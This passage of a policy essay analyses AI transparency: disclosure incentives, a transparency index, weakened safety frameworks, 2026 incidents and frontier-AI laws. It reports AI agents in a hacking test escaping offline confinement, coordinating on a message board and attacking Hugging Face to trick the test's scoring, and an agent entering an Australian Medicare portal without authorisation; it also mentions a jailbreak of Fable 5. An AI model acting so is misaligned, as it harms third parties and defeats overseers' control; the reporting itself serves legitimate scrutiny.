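| D | 30 | Nobody | Nothing |

Company D never publishes anything, but customers still know its safety score. It earns a third of what Company A earns, so it has a reason to make its model safer even though no regulator has set a standard.

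Voluntary disclosure works only if customers can check the claims. If D could falsely claim a score of 90 without being caught, so could the others, and customers would ignore all four claims and go back to expecting 60.

Voluntary disclosure also works only if publishing is cheap. Suppose publishing a report costs each developer $20 million, because it helps rivals or gives people grounds to sue. A and B still gain by publishing, but C would gain only $5 million before that cost, so it stays silent and customers can't tell it from D. Disclosure would then cover only the two safe models, leaving out both dangerous ones.

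Finally, customers have to notice the silence and draw the right conclusion from it, which they can't do if D might never have tested its model. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes another exception, in which a company doesn't know what its audience prefers. For example, a hospital might welcome strict safeguards that would annoy a programmer, so a developer that wants both as customers may prefer to say little about its safeguards.

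AI companies don't fully meet any of these conditions. Outsiders can test a released model, but they can't confirm what the developer's own tests found before release. Disclosure can also be very expensive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Reporting a model's risks could likewise expose its developer to lawsuits from people the model harms. Most people who use a chatbot will probably never read a safety report, though a company buying a model for its own product has good reason to.

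### Thirteen companies and 100 questions

Wan and colleagues measured how much companies disclose by scoring 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main models. The questions covered what went into the model, such as data and computing power (34 questions), the model and its release (30), and its use and effects (36). Two researchers scored each answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then submit corrections, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

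| Developer | Weights of main model | Score out of 100 | Risk questions met, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 95 | 5 |
| Writer | Closed | 72 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 66 | 3 |
| Anthropic | Closed | 46 | 3 |
| Google | Closed | 41 | 1 |
| Amazon | Closed | 39 | 2 |
| OpenAI | Closed | 35 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | Open | 32 | 1 |
| Meta | Open | 31 | 1 |
| Alibaba | Open | 26 | 0 |
| Mistral | Closed | 18 | 0 |
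| Midjourney | Closed | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | Closed | 14 | 0 |

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an October news report on the 2025 edition, advises caution about the fall because the criteria changed. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, and the researchers deliberately made several questions stricter. They also scored a different group of companies.

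Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs stopped publishing the computing power and energy it used for training, which it had disclosed a year earlier. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The 2024 average was high in large part because companies used these reports to publish new information, on an average of 16.6 questions each. Asking companies for information therefore works to some extent, as long as they are willing to answer.

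If companies lost much business by staying silent, IBM's score of 95 should have put pressure on the others to follow. The wide range of scores suggests that it mostly hasn't. The theory does have some support, because the four developers that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers and 23 for the two that focus on consumers. Business customers can use the information and may demand it. Even so, Amazon sells mainly to businesses and scored only 39.

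Companies are also much more willing to publish information that helps them sell their models. Twelve of the 13 companies disclosed tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Only IBM released the code and prompts that others would need to repeat its risk tests.

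The five developers with open weights averaged 50 and the eight with closed weights averaged 35, but IBM accounts for most of that gap. Without IBM, the open developers averaged 39. The median open developer scored 32, below the closed median of 37. Publishing weights reveals facts such as a model's size and structure, which many closed developers keep secret. But on the five questions about risk, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba together met two out of a possible 15, while OpenAI and Anthropic, whose main models were closed, met three each.

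Training data is missing even more often. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, so full openness is possible for an institution that doesn't have to make money from the model.

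The index can't show which company is safest. A developer gets as much credit for publishing its organisation chart as for testing a model's risks before release. A company that reported terrible test results would score better than one that kept good results private.

### What safety reports leave out

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the safety sections of model cards often consist of disclaimers, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content". They frequently omit how the developer tested the model, what failures turned up and what kind of attack defeats the safeguards. When a developer has trained a model on another model's outputs, the card tends not to mention it, so a company adapting the model can't tell where its safety behaviour came from.

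The same paper gives another reason to doubt that the market rewards disclosure. If it did, one would expect the most popular models to have the best documentation, but popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how model cards covered safety. The identity of the developer mattered much more. The paper measured coverage by counting safety-related words, which is a crude measure of quality, and people may choose a model for its price whatever its card contains. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that customers avoid models whose developers disclose little.

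Some popular products have no model card. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) looked for child-safety information in the public documents of 14 widely used image and video generators. Only the cards for OpenAI's two Sora models had sections on child safety and synthetic child sexual abuse material. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had not published a card. Their developers may have safeguards that they don't describe, but parents and regulators can't know whether they do.

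Even a report with detailed results can be hard to interpret. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which proposes a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, gives the example of a model that scores "above human average" without the developer defining the humans' expertise. Outperforming the average student is much less alarming than outperforming the average virologist. None of the 13 companies in the transparency index disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. Such overlap can affect results, as in Irregular's work on GLM-5.3, where the model often found planted flaws with the help of memorized code.

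Late disclosures are harder to study because outsiders usually learn of a delay only when it ends. In September 2026, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed six previously unreported incidents from the previous six months, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. Anyone judging OpenAI's transparency in August would not have known about them.

California's legislators cited uneven reporting by AI developers as a reason to require disclosure by law. In a passage quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), they acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

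### How promises change

A safety framework is more useful than a test report in that it commits a company to future action. But the reliability of a voluntary framework depends on the company's willingness to keep it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced the commitments of seven developers through twelve revisions of their frameworks. Of the significant changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

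That figure leaves out 173 new commitments. With those included, just under half of all significant changes were weakenings, removals or relocations. Because new commitments were added while old ones became looser, it is hard to say whether the frameworks became weaker overall. Loosening a commitment can also improve it if the original was badly designed, as Amodei fears rigid safety rules would be.

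Zhu then checked whether a reader could learn about the changes from what the company published about its revision. In eight revisions with some explanation, companies failed to clearly identify 64% of the significant changes. The figure was 30% under a more generous standard, which gives credit for mentioning the general type of commitment that changed. By the stricter standard, companies did not clearly disclose 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

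One of Google DeepMind's thresholds for dangerous AI research was a substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020–2024. The revised threshold is only an acceleration from "historical rates", which is much harder to measure. The company announced the revision by saying it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

These numbers depend on difficult judgements. Zhu, the study's sole author, used Anthropic's Claude models to do the first round of coding and to check it, although Anthropic's framework was one of those studied. No other person coded the changes independently. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a company had announced a change fully or partly, but agreed much more closely on whether the commitment had become weaker. The finding about weakening is therefore more reliable than the exact share of unannounced changes.

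### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company promised stricter safeguards once a model reached certain capability levels, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If the safeguards weren't ready, the policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

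Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement.

First, the company often couldn't tell whether a model had reached a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But those tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials with people could have provided better evidence, but by the time they finished, more powerful models were available.

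Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the danger became clearer. It found instead that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that the federal government had made little progress on safety.

Finally, a company could not provide some of the later safeguards on its own. Anthropic cites a RAND report that concludes protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept the pledge by defining the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

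An executive told TIME more bluntly that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is the prisoner's dilemma described in the case for binding rules. Anthropic would have lost the most by pausing when the technology was most dangerous and its rivals were closest, so the pledge was least likely to hold when people most needed it.

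Before that, according to Anthropic, the policy pushed the company to develop better filters for dangerous biological content, which it put into use in May 2025 at reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. Voluntary commitments seem able to produce safeguards that a company can afford, but this case suggests they can't be relied on to stop development.

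In the new version, commitments to publish replace part of the old commitment to act. Anthropic sets nonbinding safety goals and publicly grades its own progress. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It lists the stronger measures it thinks the whole industry should take, and says it will report where its own protections fall short of them. Readers may learn more about the risks than before, but the company no longer promises to stop if a report is alarming.

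In its announcement, Anthropic was frank about the main change but much less complete about the rest. Zhu counted 86 significant changes in version 3.0: 56 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, four strengthened one, and 26 were new. Anthropic didn't clearly identify 58 of the 86, including one that removed its commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

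### When disclosure does harm

A thorough report on biological risk would state which steps a model helped with and how the testers got it to help. These details would let other scientists judge the test, but they could also help an attacker. Anthropic therefore reserves the right to redact its risk reports for public safety, as well as for privacy, legal compliance and intellectual property. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a redacted passage would have helped an attacker or only embarrassed the company.

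Companies sometimes use security to justify more secrecy than they need. Wan and colleagues found that Anthropic and Google cited security when they withheld other information, yet both described their measures against theft of model weights in enough detail to get credit for disclosing them. The researchers think that disclosing this much reduces security little, if at all.

Trade secrets are a better reason not to disclose in some cases. A developer that published its data sources and training methods would save its rivals expensive experiments. IBM and Writer were the only companies in the index to disclose what their models had cost to build, about $10 million for IBM and $7–8 million for Writer. Developers of much more expensive frontier models probably have more to lose from disclosing their methods, so IBM is a somewhat unfair standard for them.

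More documentation can also mislead people. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a system for summarising published test results, warns of "safetywashing", in which a developer presents complete documentation as evidence of rigorous testing. For example, a developer could fill in every field of a form about a test that was far too easy.

A duty to publish test results can even discourage testing. Suppose customers expect a score of 60 from an untested model, and a test is equally likely to give it 80 or 40. If the developer has to publish either result, its expected earnings with the test are:

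0.5 × $80 million + 0.5 × $40 million = $60 million

In this example, the developer would earn the same without the test, so paying for one would leave it worse off. If it could hide a bad result, it would have more reason to test, but the public would see only good results. The example ignores the value of finding and fixing a problem, which gives most developers some reason to test. But a law that requires disclosure would work better if it also required the tests.

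### Who else could see the evidence

A company can avoid some of these harms by confidentially sending a public authority a detailed report with the full evidence and publishing a shorter one. The authority can then compare companies and look for dangers that several of them share, without revealing the details to attackers or rivals. But customers can't reward a safe company on the basis of a report they never see, so the pressure would have to come from the authority. Many Americans distrust the government on AI, so an official's word that a secret report was satisfactory might not reassure them.

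Independent auditors could preserve more of the pressure that customers put on developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for rigorous outside assessment of leading companies' safety and security practices. An auditor would read the unredacted evidence and publish a conclusion. In the example of the four developers, an audit would stop D from falsely claiming a score of 90 and let A prove its score without revealing its secrets.

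An auditor has to be willing to report findings the company won't like. Under version 3.0, Anthropic chooses its own reviewers, although it promises to pick experts without major conflicts of interest. Version 3.0 also requires outside review only under certain conditions, which Anthropic's models didn't meet at the time. In September 2026, Anthropic went further and announced a plan to let independent evaluators see about as much inside the company as its own risk staff can, Scripps News reported. Its legislative framework proposes letting the government assign evaluators at random, which would better address the problem of friendly auditors.

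Auditors can miss problems that nobody shows them. An employee may know that the company skipped a test or left a failure out of its report, and whistleblower protection makes it safer to report this. A confidential channel to a regulator would also reduce the risk of leaking hazardous details or trade secrets. But whistleblowing would help only if the employee recognised the problem and trusted the protection, so it can't replace regular checks.

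For changes to safety frameworks, Zhu proposes a much simpler remedy: a list of every changed commitment and whether it became stronger or weaker. A marked-up copy of the old text provides most of this information. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to version 3.1 in April 2026, its marked-up copy showed all five significant changes, while its written summaries left two of them unclear. Such a copy takes almost no effort to produce and reveals only what is already in the two public versions, so neither security nor trade secrets would justify withholding it.

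## What the incidents of 2026 show

A company's willingness to disclose matters most when its own system has harmed someone else. OpenAI was in that position twice in 2026. In June, one of its agents gained access to an Australian government website, and OpenAI didn't tell the government until September. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI admitted this the day after it connected the attack to them. Anthropic also revealed that scientists had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development.

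Cases like these show that such incidents can happen and how companies and governments respond, but not how often they happen, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed. All three involve closed models, partly because companies that run closed models keep records of their use, which makes incidents easier to discover.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran the test, ExploitGym, without the safeguards in its public products, to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they set up a message board, got onto the internet and searched other companies' systems for answers. The main intrusion into Hugging Face began on the weekend of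 11 and 12 July.

No person directed the attack. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, later examined the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it. They had misunderstood the scoring, and the attack did not improve their results.

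In records that OpenAI published in August, one agent described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". This makes it harder to believe Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the agents may not have considered the attack cheating.

The figure of 700 out of 1,200 is not the probability that an AI agent will attack another company, because the 1,200 were only the agents in the test that used the message board, and they influenced one another. When estimating a rate, this is closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

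Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets, and that the company had found no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public. Hugging Face had told the police but did not know whose agents had carried out the attack. It thought they might be running on a closed model whose safeguards had been bypassed or on an open-weight model. For five days, someone compiling examples of open-weight misuse could reasonably have included this attack.

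OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, a week after the main intrusion. The company says it connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and it announced its involvement the next day. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives a less flattering version, based on a talk by OpenAI, in which the company discovered it was responsible only when it contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation.

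### Rules for testing as well as release

Supporters of regulation can cite the attack as proof that a closed developer can harm another company before releasing anything. It is also evidence against leaving safety to the developer's judgement. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. After the agents' activity caused an outage, the company opened a security incident on 5 July, but the people leading the response didn't know how significant the earlier observations were. The hacking tests resumed within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

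But many of the proposed rules would not have applied to the attack. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, so a law requiring approval before release would not have covered it. Such a law could even lead to more tests without safeguards. The attack therefore supports rules on how companies contain models during testing more directly than it supports mandatory testing.

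Keeping the weights closed did help after the attack. In its first statement, later updated, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. This would have been impossible if the weights had been published.

OpenAI also warned in August that other models, including open-source ones, would soon have comparable abilities. People who want to restrict open weights can quote that warning, although the attack is no evidence for it. Tests in which open-weight models lag by four to seven months are better evidence.

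### Why Hugging Face used an open-weight model

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. It first tried leading commercial models, which Fortune identified as Anthropic's, but their safeguards blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines, keeping sensitive material from the attack inside the company. It says that using AI let it do in hours what would usually take days.

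Advocates of openness soon cited the attack in support of their position. OpenAI's announcement quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that AI safety "will be solved in the open". Philip Rathle, the technology chief of the software company Neo4j, cited Hugging Face's experience as an example of open models helping with defence, Cybernews reports. The companies' July letter came out three days after OpenAI's admission. Amodei's reply to the letter linked to a news report about the attack but didn't name OpenAI, according to The Indian Express.

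Hugging Face drew a narrower conclusion than some people who cite it. It advised defenders to choose a capable model that they can run themselves and have it ready before an attack. It added that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

The company credits GLM-5.2 with analysing the attack, but does not name the model that helped detect it. The case therefore shows that an open-weight model can speed up an investigation, but not that it can stop an intrusion. GLM-5.2 did this analysis despite being several months behind the best closed models. That is a good reason to keep capable open-weight models available, but a weaker reason to publish the weights of the newest ones.

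After the attack, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its special-access programme for vetted defenders. Joining such a programme beforehand could have prevented the refusals, but Hugging Face would still have had to send the material to another company. One investigation isn't enough to determine whether attackers or defenders gain more from open weights overall.

### Six days inside OpenAI

Much of what the public knows about the agents' motives comes from an outside investigation that no law required. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and METR took no payment. They said that, apart from the exceptions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Greenblatt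 called the access an excellent precedent.

However, OpenAI decided what the investigators could examine. They could study the agents' behaviour only between 7 and 13 July, although the message boards had existed since May and the agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of the company's own investigation or its plans to prevent another attack.

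The outside investigators had no mandate to check one of OpenAI's most reassuring claims. OpenAI (2026) says in its technical report that the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the attack as unsafe. If so, the danger came mainly from testing without those safeguards, and customers have less to worry about.

METR has since called for independent investigations into what the root causes of such incidents are and whether the developer's remedies would work. It acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. A developer might agree to such an investigation voluntarily, but it would have the most reason to refuse when it expected embarrassing findings.

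### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is a harder test of voluntary notice, because the victim hadn't noticed anything. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent* reports that the agent reached "public and non-public files". The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced this on 23 September. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that he said no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agent had accessed patient records.

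The harm seems to have been small, but the delay was long. OpenAI discovered the access in August while reviewing its models' behaviour, according to The Geek's *ИИ-агент OpenAI взломал сайт австралийского правительства*. This date is less certain than the others because it comes from a short item on a Russian technology site.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | From 11 July | 18 June |
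| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, within days | OpenAI, in August |
| When OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| How the public found out | Hugging Face announced it on 16 July | Albanese announced it on 23 September |

OpenAI quickly contacted Hugging Face once it knew, but Hugging Face had already published an account of the attack and gone to the police, so the truth might well have come out even if OpenAI had said nothing. Australia, by contrast, depended on OpenAI to volunteer the information, which came 84 days after the access.

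Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the incident. He called it unacceptable that OpenAI had sent its notice to a general email address at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. Three other government health websites may also have been affected, according to Kıbrıs Genç TV's *OpenAI Avustralya hükümetinin web sitesini hackledi*.

A legal deadline for reporting would have shortened only part of the delay. OpenAI took 40 days to report the access if it discovered it on 1 August, or ten days if it discovered it on 31 August. A limit of 15 days from discovery, similar to the one in Anthropic's proposed framework, would have made the first delay illegal but allowed the second. In either case, at least six weeks had passed before the company noticed the access. Reducing that part of the delay would require a duty to monitor agents or better detection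 by the websites.

The government's own systems also missed the intrusion, and Albanese said an investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Almost two weeks passed between OpenAI's email and his announcement. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts revealed delays in Canberra too.

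OpenAI went looking for such incidents and reported one that nobody else had found, which is a fair point in favour of voluntary disclosure. Heavy penalties for each incident could discourage companies from looking. But a law could penalise late reporting without penalising discovery, and it could specify whom companies must tell.

### Biological research with Claude

On 10 September, the day OpenAI emailed Services Australia, Anthropic published its own disclosure, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It describes five cases of biological research that could help people develop either medicines or weapons. The users were working scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, or customers of resellers who hid where they were. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

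| Subject of the research | What Anthropic's safeguards did |
|---|---|
| Changes to the chikungunya virus | Blocked help with a grant application |
| Bird flu in mammals | Restricted the researcher to older, weaker models |
| Viruses related to smallpox | Allowed Claude to draft a grant application in about an hour |
| Animal venoms | Left the work largely unblocked |
| Redesigned toxins | Left the work largely unblocked |

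Anthropic investigated the first case partly because the research was to take place at a military institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists hidden access to Claude. A company can discover this only if users' requests pass through its systems, as they do with a closed model. The investigators could connect the one suspicious request to other accounts and warn governments and other AI companies.

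Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, responded by saying that only trusted researchers should have access to models with these abilities, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026). Anthropic also favours special access for vetted biologists, because its filters can't reliably identify a user's intentions. In the venom and toxin cases, the filters allowed most of the work by design, since they are meant mainly to stop novices from making known weapons.

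Detecting the activity also didn't stop it. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May, but the operator regained access within days. The operator had also built a system that used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude later helped edit the results.

Keeping a model closed does not guarantee that anyone monitors its use, either. For 11 months up to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on conversations that about 50,000 contractors had with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

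Outsiders can't check most of Anthropic's account because it withheld the names of the institutions and countries, saying that naming the scientists or their laboratories could expose them to harm. That concern is reasonable, but a company that sells closed models also benefits from showing that it can catch misuse. *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026) quotes a critic on X who accused the media of repeating Anthropic's unverifiable claims. A confidential audit could answer that objection.

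News coverage also confused the cases with laboratory evaluations. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the cases provide evidence of the models' capability but not of real-world weapons development. Anthropic's report says this about laboratory evaluations. The cases are evidence that people doing potentially dangerous research want to use these models and will evade restrictions to do so. Anthropic says they are not evidence that a biological threat aided by Claude is imminent.

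The disclosure doesn't establish how common such research is either. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The count leaves out efforts whose links to those institutions Anthropic missed, and any that used an open-weight model instead.

Some users combine closed and open models. In one case from the same report, a consultant used Claude to build a phone-monitoring system for Mali's intelligence service, and the finished system ran on a local model. Anthropic could see the design work and ban the consultant, but the ban did not affect the system already in use. Whether closed models are safer in such cases depends on what people do after a ban.

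## What legislatures and governments have done

By the end of 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had binding laws on frontier models, while Congress had passed none. The three state laws mostly require disclosure. Even without a federal law on frontier models, the US Commerce Department cut off access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with an unpublished letter.

### California's disclosure law

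In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required shutdown capabilities and outside audits. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report safety incidents.

SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). These developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and, every three months, send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The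 attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Employees can sue a company that punishes them for reporting a danger, but the law gives victims no right to sue over a breach.

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 don't explain why he signed SB 53. He objected in his veto message that SB 1047 singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how risky their use was, but SB 53 also has a size threshold.

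The politics had changed, however. Newsom had convened a group of experts, who recommended an approach they called "trust, but verify". In July 2025 Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, expanded SB 53 to follow their advice, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. A veto would have meant rejecting advice Newsom had asked for. Anthropic endorsed the bill that September. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports that the company welcomed the bill's reliance on disclosure instead of prescribed technical measures.

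The bill had also become weaker. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that it lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group of employees it protects as whistleblowers. The bill gained expert backing, a leading developer's support and lighter duties within a few months, so it is impossible to say which secured Newsom's signature.

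Outsiders can only partly see how well companies comply, because the quarterly risk summaries are confidential. As of February 2026, the state had not released its official incident reporting system, although developers could use contact details on the office's website, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The law also gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they "discover" it, but doesn't define that word. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance nationally and abroad.

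The incidents of 2026 suggest SB 53's definitions are narrow. A critical safety incident can be unauthorised access to a model's weights, a loss of control that injures or kills someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to get round safety controls. A catastrophic risk is one of roughly 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's agent hurt nobody when it entered the Australian Medicare portal, so the law probably didn't require a report. The attack on Hugging Face is less clear, because some of the agents' behaviour might count as deceiving the developer.

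### Illinois and New York

Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither California nor New York requires. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law, and the attorney general receives the result. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and penalties reach $3 million per violation, according to Mondaq's *Illinois SB 315*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

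New York's RAISE Act takes effect on the same day. Like the other two laws, it covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

An audit makes false reports riskier but doesn't strengthen a weak safety framework, so a company can pass by meeting minimal commitments. The penalties are also small for the largest developers. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of that revenue and a $3 million fine is 0.015%. A series of violations would cost more, and a public lawsuit might worry a company more than the fine.

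### Europe's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act goes further and is the only one of these laws with an explicit exemption for open models, though the exemption is narrower than its name suggests.

Article 53 of the Act gives developers of general-purpose models four main duties:

- Keep technical documentation for the authorities.
- Give information to companies that build on the model.
- Have a policy for complying with copyright law.
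- Publish a summary of the training data.

The exemption removes only the first two. It also frees developers outside the EU from having to appoint a representative there. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence that lets people use, change and redistribute the model. The developer doesn't have to release the training data or code, so a model that is merely open-weight can qualify. A model whose licence forbids certain uses may not qualify.

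The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% would be $600 million.

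A separate provision exempts AI systems (products built on models) that are free and open-source. The exemption doesn't cover prohibited uses, high-risk systems such as hiring software, or products where people must be told that they are dealing with AI.

| Law | Testing | Outside audit | Power to stop a release | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers report their own assessments | No | No | Same duties as closed models |
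| New York RAISE Act | Developers report under their own frameworks | No | No | Same duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers report their own assessments | Every year | No | Same duties |
| EU AI Act | Required for models with systemic risk | No | Yes | Fewer duties below the systemic-risk level, the same above it |

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. That power is of little use once the weights are public, so the Act can prevent harm from an open-weight model only if the developer tests it properly before publication.

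### The letter that switched off Fable 5

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 began with a tip from Amazon, a competitor. An Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, that might let people use the model for cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about it, according to Tech Policy Press. Anthropic replied that the problem also affected models that had been on the market for months. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that officials had already tried to persuade the company to pause the release.

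The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or its less restricted version, Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The letter was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

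Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* traces the legal basis to export regulations that let the department confidentially inform a single company that it now needs a licence. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses (15 C.F.R. § 744.22) and a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)).

Neither fits well. The first concerns users from listed countries, including China and Russia, while the letter covered foreigners from every country. A more basic question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A user in Paris receives the model's answers but never sees its weights. In 2016 the department explained that potential access to a technology isn't a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

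The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But the regulations don't treat showing a foreigner a program's machine-readable code as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considered the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued to challenge the order.

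The department relented before a court ruled on the question. It exempted some trusted partners on 26 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American institutions. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, none of this appeared in the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

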